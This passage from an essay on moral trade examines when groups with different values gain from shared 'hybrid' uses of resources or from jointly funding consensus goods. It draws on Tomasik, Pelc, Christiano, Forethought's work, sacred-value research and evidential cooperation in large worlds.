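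How quickly value falls as land use moves away from one side's favorite also matters in both settings. A small move may take away most of the value, as light farming does for a specialized bird, or hardly any, as light shade does for berries. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that each value system has one highly particular best use, so they in effect predict that value systems will resemble the birds. The wildlife studies illustrate that possibility, but they are not evidence about value systems, because birds evolved in habitats that nobody designed to produce food as well.

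The numbers from crops don't apply to value systems either. Crop mixtures average 1.2 to 1.3 because plants compete for light but differ in their seasons and in how they get nitrogen. Nothing about bliss and wisdom makes a total of 1.3 more likely than 1.0 or 1.9. Farmers and researchers have presumably tried mostly pairs they expected to grow well together, so the averages may be too high even for randomly chosen crops.

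Farmers also have far fewer designs to choose from than an advanced civilization would. They can breed a shorter bean or move a row of solar panels, but nobody can redesign a kingfisher to thrive on a cocoa farm. Designers of digital minds might be able to change both the mind and its work until the two fit together. But the same technology would also improve each side's favorite use of the resources, just as fertilizer helps a cereal that grows alone. A hybrid that serves both sides would lose some of its advantage if it improved more slowly.

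## Value systems that object to shared use

A design can include everything a group asked for and still be unacceptable to that group, because people who share a resource may care about one another's reasons for using it and about what else happens on the same ground. In intercropping, by contrast, a farmer's reasons for planting maize beside soybeans do not affect the soybean yield.

### When one side's good is the other's evil

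*No Easy Eutopia* describes environmentalists who might see any widespread settlement of other star systems as a moral catastrophe and want most of the reachable universe to remain a nature preserve forever. Other people think a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren one, so they would see the preserve as wasting almost everything. If the environmentalists value a planet because nobody lives on it, no use of that planet can satisfy both groups.

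Redesigning the settlement can help if the preservers object only to particular effects of it. Those who care about how the sky looks might accept digital minds deep inside lifeless planets, but those who want the planets untouched would not.

Otherwise the settlers have to offer something else. Using Tomasik's scheme of weights, suppose a settled star system has a weight of 1 for the settlers and −1 for the preservers, so every gain for one side is a loss for the other. Suppose also that restoring wild land on Earth has a weight of 3 for the preservers and −0.5 for the settlers, who would have to pay for it. Two new settlements and one restoration are together worth 1.5 to the settlers and 1 to the preservers. Both sides gain, although the settled planets still serve only the settlers.

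Pelc points out that political polarization makes such deals harder to find. As people's opinions on religion, climate change and vaccines line up with their party, opponents run out of subjects that matter to only one of them.

The benefit of sharing also depends on whether people's values extend to what others do. In Pelc's example, a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can observe their own holy days. This suits both because neither wants to change the other's religious practice. Annie and Bob may be less tolerant. With separate temples they had 10 hours of worship each, and with a shared one they had 30 each. If Annie thinks an hour of Bob's worship does as much harm as an hour of her own does good, the shared temple is worth 30 − 30 = 0 to her, and separate temples are worth 10 − 10 = 0. If Bob feels the same way about Annie's worship, they would both do better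 to build no temple and spend the money on a hospital.

An opponent with enough power may refuse to bargain. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have banned even though, from a hedonist's perspective, they are arguably the best goods money can buy.

### How a trace of harm can spoil a good future

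Some people would accept a hybrid that did no harm, but they care far more about any harm it does than about the good. Even a bounded value system that gives goods and bads equal weight can lead to this, depending on how it combines them.

Suppose g star systems' worth of good things achieves g/(g + 1) of the highest possible value, so a happy, free society around one star is already halfway to the ceiling. Under separate aggregation, the bad things, b, have a curve of their own, and the value of the future is the difference between the two results:

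g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1)

Under joint aggregation, the bads cancel an equal amount of goods first, and the curve applies to what remains. When there is at least as much good as bad, the value is:

(g − b)/(g − b + 1)

The table applies both methods to a civilization that spans 10²² stars. It also includes a version of separate aggregation in which each star system's worth of bads subtracts 1, without limit. The results are rounded.

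| What the civilization contains | Separate, with a floor | Separate, with no floor | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One star system's worth of bads | Just under 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One part in a million bad | 0 | −10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Equal goods and bads | 0 | −5 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| Equal goods and bads, plus one more good star system | 0 | −5 × 10²¹ | 0.5 |

*No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a best feasible future. The second row falls short of this under separate aggregation, although only one part in 10²² is bad. That fraction of the world's wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

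Suppose the two sides fill the universe with robot wildlife, and one part in a million of the result is suffering. A redesign that made the suffering a million times rarer would still leave 10¹⁰ star systems' worth of suffering. The redesign would achieve almost nothing on the view with a floor, because the value of the future would still round to 0, but it would remove nearly all of the harm on the view with no floor. Extra galaxies would do little to make up for the suffering on either view, because the value of the goods is already close to its ceiling.

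Reducing suffering elsewhere could be better compensation. Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonization but is willing to let others pursue it, and hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering.

People who hold these views might therefore do better with a shared design that limits suffering everywhere than with control of half the universe and no say over the rest.

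Joint aggregation is much easier to satisfy but has a strange consequence, shown in the last two rows. A universe with equal amounts of good and bad is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system makes it mostly great. A floor is also hard to defend, because once a future is close to the floor, a slight increase in goods would justify a vast amount of further suffering. *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that separate aggregation without a meaningful floor may be the least implausible kind of bounded view. If so, the most defensible bounded views are also among the hardest to satisfy with a hybrid.

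Redesigning a hybrid does more to satisfy linear value systems that weigh bads heavily. Suppose a hybrid provides 80% of the best possible goods, but 1% of the resources go to a use that does 100 times as much harm as the best use of those resources would do good. The relative yield is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. Cutting the harmful share to 0.1% raises the yield to 0.7, and each further cut raises it proportionally.

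### Real predators and pure temples

Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in *Consciousness Explained* that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods, even if he didn't see them, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". Secretly replacing the predators with convincing robots would leave Dennett's experience the same but remove what he valued, because he cared that the animals were real.

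Designers could try to change the living animals instead, perhaps by breeding prey that feel no pain when a predator catches them. Someone who only wanted real, living predators might accept this, but anyone who wanted nature without human interference would object to the breeding as much as to the robots.

People can also object to a shared use because it makes something impure. Suppose Annie's congregation and a group of traders consider building a hall that would be a temple one day a week and a market on the other six. The traders would get 90% of what they could get from a hall of their own. If Annie only minds the smell of fish, she might put her relative yield at 0.6, for a total of 1.5. If she thinks that buying and selling defiles a temple, her yield is 0 and the total is 0.9, even though the hall has everything her services need. A dividing wall and a second entrance might satisfy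 her. The two groups would then split the floor space but still share the foundations and roof.

Some objections concern people's motives, which are harder to redesign. Pelc suggests that people who judge acts by duty might see moral trade as a trick. A supporter of abortion rights may want others to respect a woman's autonomy out of conviction, not in exchange for something. Some critics of happy servants similarly object to the makers' reasons for creating them. Pelc also replies on behalf of Kantians, who put duty first, that a voluntary exchange respects the other person's reason and agency and helps that person do what duty requires.

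Objections about authenticity and purity often attach to particular things, such as one person's woods or one congregation's temple, so they need not rule out joint production everywhere. Protecting those things takes few resources, and the two sides could reserve them and use hybrids for the rest. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks every forest in the universe should be wild. Reserving things also gives people a reason to exaggerate their objections. If Annie can get a hall to herself by calling the market a defilement, the traders can't easily tell whether she means it.

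### Sacred values

The traders might offer Annie money to overlook the market, but this could make her angrier. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. The paper calls exchanging something sacred for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic trade-off.

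One experiment measured student activists' moral outrage at different purchases on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 2.68 for ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and 4.48 for taboo ones, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all found the taboo purchases outrageous, but libertarians hardly minded them.

In another experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital administrator who could save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, the only available liver could go to him or to another sick child. The administrator decided either quickly and easily or after long thought.

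| Administrator's choice in the taboo version | Outrage after a quick decision | Outrage after a slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

When an administrator had to weigh Johnny's life against money, participants thought worse of him if he hesitated, even if he then saved Johnny. In the tragic version, where he had to weigh two sacred things against each other, thinking for a long time reduced average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. A long negotiation over a hybrid might therefore offend people who think it weighs something sacred against money, but reassure people who think it weighs two sacred things.

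Tomasik thinks the research on sacred values suggests that people will give up something sacred more readily for something else sacred than for money. The hospital experiment supports this only indirectly, because its participants judged someone else's decision and gave up nothing themselves. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports more direct evidence from experiments with Israelis and Palestinians. Offers of material incentives increased violent opposition to compromise over sacred issues, but opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. The traders might therefore do better to close their market on the congregation's holy days than to offer Annie a share of the profits.

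A value with infinite weight would rule out any hybrid that sacrificed even a little of it. Perhaps few people treat their sacred values this way. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may not match what they declare, and Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when somebody presents it as routine or tragic. But this may only show that clever wording can get people to accept trade-offs they would reject if they thought clearly.

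Some sacred places can serve both sides of a conflict with little change. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined 256 possible peace deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. Both groups tended to favor certain elements of the deals, including unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone. But opening the Temple Mount to everyone would not settle whether the Temple should be rebuilt there, because access is easier to share than the right to build.

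### Whether political opponents would trade

Pelc tested people's willingness to make moral trades in two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans. In the first, 2,244 respondents imagined that they had $100 for a cause they supported and that someone else was about to give $100 to the opposing cause. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both give the money instead to a charity the respondent had already chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Pelc randomly assigned respondents to a deal about either party politics or abortion, and 86% accepted the political deal, compared with 73% for abortion.

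Respondents also chose their main reason for hesitating. Some had practical doubts, such as whether Taylor would keep the agreement or whether their own side used donations more effectively. Others objected that the deal would betray their beliefs, or that nobody should make deals about moral or political beliefs. Practical doubts outnumbered these moral objections by 39% to 18% for party politics, but only by 37% to 29% for abortion.

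Before seeing the deal, half of the respondents read that members of Congress often agree to vote for each other's bills. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept the deal. The effect was stronger among people who judged acts mainly by duty and absent among people who judged them mainly by results. As with the hospital administrator, the wrong comparison can apparently make a deal less acceptable without changing its terms.

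Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. It took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and sent the money to public parks. About 83% of the 2,139 respondents still accepted the deal.

| Respondent | Accepted with a moderate opponent | Accepted with a strongly committed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate partisan | 89% | 87% |
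| Strong partisan | 77% | 79% |

In Pelc's model, a strongly committed opponent should be a more attractive partner, because that person gives up more by redirecting a donation. But the opponent's commitment made almost no difference, perhaps because people also disliked dealing with a committed opponent. Atheists were more willing than believers to accept the deal, and believers were less willing the more religion mattered to them. Telling respondents that their opponent had agreed didn't significantly improve their attitude toward the other party.

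The money in both experiments was imaginary, and accepting a deal on a survey is easier than giving up a real donation. The deals also didn't require people to share anything they held sacred, only to stop working against each other. The results suggest that most Americans don't treat a $100 political donation as sacred, but people who would redirect a donation might still refuse to share a temple.

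### Value that grows faster than resources

People who object to a split because they would rather gamble on getting everything may still accept a hybrid. For example, Tomasik describes agents who value a brain by the square of its size, and who would therefore rather toss a coin for all the matter than divide it. If two such agents can both use one enormous brain, they don't have to divide the matter or gamble for it.

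Suppose one side wants the brain to be blissful and the other wants it to be wise. In the earlier example, a mind with both traits took 120 units of computing power, and a mind with one took 100. A shared brain made from all the matter would therefore be worth as much to each side as a single-trait brain five sixths the size. Each side would get (5/6)², or 69%, of its best possible outcome, compared with an expected 50% from the coin toss.

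The shared design has to be better than it would for linear value systems. Suppose a mind with one trait took 100 units and a mind with both took 150. The shared brain would then be worth as much to each side as a single-trait brain two thirds the size. Two linear sides would each get 67% of the maximum value and prefer that to the 50% they would get from a split. If value instead grew with the square of brain size, each side would get only 44% and prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50% on average. For these sides to prefer the shared brain, it has to be worth as much as a single-trait brain at least 71% of the maximum size, because 0.71² is about 0.5.

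When one side is stronger, it is better to compensate that side with chances than with resources. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a fight and B has 20%. The first shared brain gives A only 69%, so A would rather fight. The table shows two ways to bring A back to 80%.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 80% | 20% |
| Shared brain, with 37% of the matter reserved for A's trait | 80% | 28% |
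| Lottery with a 35% chance that A takes everything and a 65% chance of the shared brain | 80% | 45% |

The lottery is better for B because it never makes the shared brain smaller. Both sides would have to trust each other to honor the result, and B would have to accept a one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

*No Easy Eutopia* considers such value systems very implausible and calls them "ultra-fanatical", because they would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. The square rule may also have a physical limit. A brain the size of the Virgo Supercluster could hardly think as one mind, because signals would take so long to cross it. If a brain gains nothing from growing beyond some smaller size, the agent would have to fill the universe with many separate brains. Their total value would grow in proportion to their number, so over most of the universe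 the agent would behave as if its value system were linear.

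## Goods that everyone values a little

Groups with different favorite goods can sometimes gain more by putting their resources into a consensus good, which they all value, than by combining their favorites. Each group then gives up its idiosyncratic goods, which no other group values. This requires a suitable consensus good and a way to get every group to contribute, but not a clever design.

### From poor relief to distant galaxies

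The idea began as an argument about charity. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman observed that someone distressed by poverty benefits from its relief no matter who pays. Many people might therefore be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. Social pressure can provide that assurance in a small community, but usually not in a large, impersonal society. Friedman, although a defender of free markets, accepted this as a reason for governments to set a minimum standard of living. The economists Hochman and Rodgers developed the argument in 1969.

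In *Moral public goods*, Christiano uses the term for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons. His example is a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value giving away a dollar only a hundredth as much as keeping it. If every noble is taxed a dollar, the peasants receive $1,000, which each noble values ten times as much as the dollar they pay.

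The nobles would slightly prefer a 90% income tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone in the kingdom, to no tax at all. Their favorite rate would be about 45%. Christiano likewise thinks the argument supports redistributing something like half of income, not 99%.

A commenter objected that some people are more generous than others, so the most generous could pay for poor relief by themselves. This works only if generosity varies enormously. In the kingdom, a noble who gives voluntarily has to care about the peasants 1,000 times as much as one who supports a small tax, because the tax splits the cost among 1,000 nobles. In a country with millions of taxpayers, the ratio is more than a million to one.

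Forethought's essay on moral public goods, by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies the argument to the far future. People would get little personal benefit from owning galaxies they will never visit, so most of what they could want from those galaxies is moral or ideological.

### A million people with a galaxy each

In the essay's main example, each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with a consensus good, something everyone values, such as happy, flourishing civilizations. Each person values their own copies 1,000 times as much as the consensus good and places almost no value on anyone else's copies. Both values increase linearly with quantity.

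Suppose a million people each control one galaxy, and each values a galaxy devoted to the consensus good at 1 and a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000. Each person gets 1,000 if everyone makes copies and 1,000,000 if everyone switches to the consensus good. In general, if N people value their favorites k times as much as the consensus good, switching together multiplies what each of them gets by N/k.

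Someone who switched alone would lose 1,000 times as much as they gained, but any group of more than 1,000 people would gain by switching together. Everyone else would gain even more, because they would keep their copies and still benefit from the group's switch.

The consensus good has a relative yield, the measure used for hybrids, of only 0.1% for each person, because each person thinks the best use of all million galaxies would be to fill them with copies of themselves. But it has this yield for a million people at once, so its relative yield total is 1,000.

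### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is:

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on their own copies, and g is what everybody together spends on the consensus good. Spending on basics has diminishing returns, while value rises linearly with spending on the other two. The table shows how people would spend a total of $100 trillion.

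| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares and no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People spend each dollar where it adds the most. If they have already spent x dollars on basics, an extra dollar adds 1/(2√x) there, 0.025 on copies and 5 × 10⁻¹² on the consensus good. Basics add more than copies until x reaches $400, where 1/(2√x) falls to 0.025. After that, both the sole owner and the uncoordinated people spend everything further on copies.

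When 10 billion people coordinate, for each dollar one person gives, each of the others gives a dollar too. That person's dollar therefore adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, which is twice what a dollar spent on copies adds. So people buy no copies, and they stop buying basics at $100, where another dollar spent on basics also adds 0.05.

A coordinated dollar adds 5 × 10⁻¹² for each person who takes part, so 5 billion people must take part for it to match the 0.025 from copies. With fewer people, no money goes to the consensus good.

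Coordination can redirect almost all spending without making anyone much better off. In the table, it nearly doubles each person's utility, from 260 to 505. If there were 6 billion people with $10,000 each, 97% of the money would still go to the consensus good, but the deal would make each person only 19% better off. The thousandfold gain in the first example came from having 1,000 times as many people as the deal needed.

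Forethought thinks people might well value idiosyncratic goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as consensus goods, and finds a few billion times somewhat plausible. It therefore favors spreading power among many people, as long as they can coordinate. A single ruler with the preferences in the table would spend almost everything on copies.

### When a consensus good beats a hybrid

Two equal partners can at most double what they each get, and hybrids that come close to this are probably rare between linear value systems. Consensus goods have no such limit when more people join. The table compares consensus goods with the earlier design for minds with several valued traits, showing what each party gets as a multiple of what it would get from an equal split.

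| Number of equal parties | Minds with one trait for each party | Consensus good worth a tenth of each party's favorite | Consensus good worth a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | Just under 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Two parties should look for a hybrid unless they value the consensus good more than half as much as their favorite goods, but a million parties should look for a consensus good even if they care about it very little.

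They also have to share some values while differing on others. If everyone wanted exactly the same things, they would fund them without a deal, and if they had nothing in common, there would be no shared goal to fund. As with hybrids, present agreement may be a poor guide to future agreement, partly because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many different aims, as Forethought points out. But not everyone has to agree, since any people who share a goal can make a deal among themselves.

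People may also care less about a good than they claim. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked why, if citizens really want to end poverty, their governments coordinate on pollution and arms control but hardly on foreign aid. The reply was that international coordination is usually weak, so the lack of it on foreign aid is little evidence that citizens don't care about poverty.

### Free riding and contracts

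Either party to a two-party deal can stop it by refusing, so neither can benefit without contributing. When a million people are involved, one refusal makes almost no difference, so each person would like the others to fund the consensus good while continuing to make copies of themselves. Charging for access, as ports may once have done for lighthouses, doesn't help, because someone who only wants flourishing civilizations to exist gets what they want as soon as those civilizations exist.

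Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, but taxes also take money from people who don't value the good, and a minority's favorite causes may get nothing. Social norms are less coercive, but Forethought doubts that they work in groups of more than a few hundred or a few thousand people. Norms can also enforce arbitrary goals and are hard to renegotiate.

Christiano (2020), in *Distributed public goods provision*, suggests a more exact norm, under which each person gives 100 times what they would personally gain if the good received 1% more funding. Suppose a park has a budget of $10,000, and an extra $100 would be worth $2 to each of 50 neighbors. Each neighbor should then give $200. Together they give $10,000, and an extra dollar would be worth a dollar to all of them combined, so the budget is the right size. The norm specifies how much to give, but it gives a free rider no reason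 to follow it.

An assurance contract would let people promise to pay only if enough others do. If it needs everybody's signature, nobody can free ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is only 37%, and with a million people it is practically zero.

A lower threshold brings back the temptation to free ride. Forethought models 1,000 people who value the consensus good at 1% of their own copies. Each can promise $1, and the contract takes effect if at least 900 sign. A signer then gains 900 × 0.01 − 1, or 8, while someone who didn't sign gains 9. Signing is worthwhile only if one's signature is likely enough to be the 900th. If everyone is equally likely to sign, people are indifferent between signing and not signing when each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the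 contract then succeeds only a third of the time. It would also be stable for exactly 900 people to sign, but everyone would rather be among the 100 who don't.

The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. If 100 million people value the consensus good 0.1% as much as their copies, it succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, a successful contract still returns $900 for each dollar a person pays, but it hardly ever succeeds. Forethought gives the probability as 0.001%, but calculating it from the model gives about 0.1%, so the essay may have a misprint, with 0.001% in place of 0.001.

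Other contracts have similar weaknesses. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small reward if too few people sign. This makes signing less risky but doesn't address the main temptation, which is to withhold one's money and hope the contract succeeds anyway. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, but somebody has to provide the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some one-time arrangements, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone will contribute. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid before.

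Advanced technology might make free riding easier. Suppose minds can rewrite their own values, and everyone knows that somebody will soon offer a contract to all who care about the consensus good. Anyone who stops caring about the good before the offer will predictably refuse to contribute, so the organizer will leave them out and sign up the others. This is the ideal result by their original values. But everyone has the same incentive, and if they all stop caring, nobody will fund the good.

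The organizer could announce in advance that the contract must include everyone who ever cared about the good. Anyone who stopped caring would then make the deal fail, which would be bad by their original values, so they would have no reason to change their values. This requires reliable records of what everyone used to value, and the organizer must make the announcement before anyone commits to refusing. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best option at present, and that a world of millions of independent states would probably fund too little of these goods.

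### Other ways of valuing the two goods

The consensus good doesn't always gain from coordination or from spreading power. For 100 people with four kinds of preferences, the table shows what share of all resources would go to the consensus good if one of them owned everything, or if all of them had equal shares.

| What each person wants | One owner | 100 people, uncoordinated | 100 people, coordinated |
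|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods, linearly, with their own favorite worth 50 times as much | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both goods, each with value that grows as the square root of spending on it | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| First 1 unit for themselves out of a total of 200, then only the consensus good | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| To spend a fixed 10% of their resources on the consensus good | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, one owner soon runs into diminishing returns on private wants and turns to the consensus good. A hundred people with smaller shares would still be satisfying their private wants, so spreading power is harmful unless they coordinate. In the third row, spreading power is harmful even with coordination. Each person values a unit of the consensus good at 1/200 of their first private unit, so even if all 100 contribute a unit, each values the total at only half of that private unit and satisfies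 the private want first.

Coordination never reduces spending on the consensus good in the table, and Forethought found the same for the preferences it checked. But it has no effect in the last row, which Forethought thinks may describe how people behave today. Donors rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. One explanation is that a person's selfish and altruistic sides bargain over the budget. If both sides have the same kind of diminishing returns, Nash's rule gives each side a fixed share of the budget, regardless of what that share can buy.

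Christiano suggests a different explanation. People may give to charity the way they contribute to a local park, even though their own gift is too small to make a difference they would notice. Someone who wants to give a fair share has little reason to give more when the charity becomes more effective. They might still agree to give a much larger share if everyone else did, which surveys of individual donors don't test.

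### Cooperation with distant agents

Coordination may be possible without contracts or taxes. Suppose two computer programs with identical code play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The programs can't communicate, but they will make the same choice, so some philosophers think each should cooperate. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends this reasoning to civilizations too far apart to affect each other. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents who reason much as humans do, and a human's choice is then evidence of theirs. Cooperating on this basis is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

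Forethought thinks consensus goods are very well suited to reasoning that treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If an agent spends a dollar on copies of itself, that is evidence that many similar agents will spend a dollar on copies of themselves. Those copies are worthless to the first agent unless they are of an exact duplicate of it. But if the agent spends the dollar on the consensus good, it also values what similar agents spend on that good. The size of this advantage depends on the number of correlated agents who share the consensus value, divided by the number who share the idiosyncratic one.

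Suppose an agent has nine exact duplicates elsewhere, and each dollar it gives to the consensus good is evidence that 10 million other agents will give a cent more on average. If it spends a dollar on copies of itself, it can expect its duplicates to do the same, for a total of $10. If it gives the dollar to the consensus good, it can expect a total of about $100,000. That is 10,000 times as much money, so an agent that values its copies 1,000 times as much as the consensus good still gets ten times as much value from giving to the consensus good. Forethought thinks the real ratio of spending could exceed 10³⁰. The incentive to free ride disappears, because an agent that keeps its money has evidence that the others will keep theirs. Even a dictator who owned the whole Earth would have a reason to contribute.

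All of this depends on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. It recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and an act on Earth has no effect on agents beyond its reach. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses a prisoner's dilemma from the philosopher David Lewis to show how much the theories differ. Two prisoners who stay silent get $1,000,000 each, and two who betray each other get $1,000 each. If only one betrays, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal theory always recommends betrayal, because it adds $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. Evidential theory recommends silence if there is more than a 50.05% chance that both will choose the same way.

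People who follow evidential theory end up richer in cases like this, and its supporters count that in its favor. Causal theorists reply that those people merely had better opportunities. Lewis objected that evidential theory recommends an irrational, ostrich-like policy of managing the news, but Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

*ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which defends evidential cooperation, acknowledges that causal theory has a lot of academic support. It also describes a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised as an argument against that theory. You must bet on whether past events will cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if this is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes Bet 2 therefore wins $1, and anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1.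 Ahmed argues that causal theory still recommends Bet 1, because you can't change the past and Bet 1 has the better payoff whatever the past was. Some philosophers question whether this is a genuine decision problem.

Even someone who accepts evidential theory may have few useful partners. Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, asks whether Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match that of Alice before lunch or that of a stranger from another part of the universe who accepts the same decision theory. The earlier Alice seems much more likely to match, and she also has the same values. Decisions usually match because of shared genes, upbringing and experience, which also shape values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks agents may be much more correlated with those who share their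 values. The Forethought essay's authors disagree about how close this link is.

The objection is strongest for exchanges between value systems. Treutlein shows that agents can't gain from such exchanges if they are certain that all the others share their values. But a consensus good can benefit even identical agents if their other wants are personal. Suppose a million duplicates of Alice each want luxuries for themselves and don't care whether the other Alices have any. They also all want flourishing civilizations anywhere. Every Alice gains if they all switch from luxuries to funding civilizations. If Alice instead wants people like her to live in luxury everywhere, the duplicates already support her favorite aim, and switching gains her nothing.

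Alice also has to care about places she can never reach. In a discussion of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, its defenders concede that the idea matters much less to people who don't care about such places.

### Whether the consensus good is worth funding

When enough people coordinate, it hardly matters how much each of them cares about the consensus good. In the example of the million galaxies, someone who values it a tenth as much as copies of themselves and someone who values it a thousandth as much would both agree to give everything. Forethought concludes that how selfish people are may matter less than which goods they agree on.

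People could agree to fund something bad. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as possible shared aims, and worries that coalitions might pay for excessive punishment. Coalitions might also turn large parts of space into nature preserves, which Forethought considers worthless. An outsider might prefer that people had spent the money on themselves. Suppose the million galaxy owners agree to build monuments, and an outsider rates a galaxy of monuments at 10 and a galaxy of anybody's happy copies at 50. The deal makes each owner a thousand times better off by their own standards, but destroys 80% of the value by the outsider's. Forethought doesn't expect such losses to outweigh the gains, because most people's values don't directly conflict.

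If there are objective moral facts, many people might give at least some weight to whatever is really best, so it would be a natural consensus good. But they may instead choose something narrower that they want much more, like the nationalist described earlier, who preferred a project with a billion compatriots to one with all 10 billion people.

Even an agreement among all humans could favor human-like minds, although other kinds of mind might get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Cooperation with distant aliens would include a wider range of minds, and the goods they all valued might be more likely to be the best ones. But the civilizations capable of such cooperation might share little except a desire for things that are useful to almost any civilization, such as survival, growth and knowledge, which may have no value in themselves.
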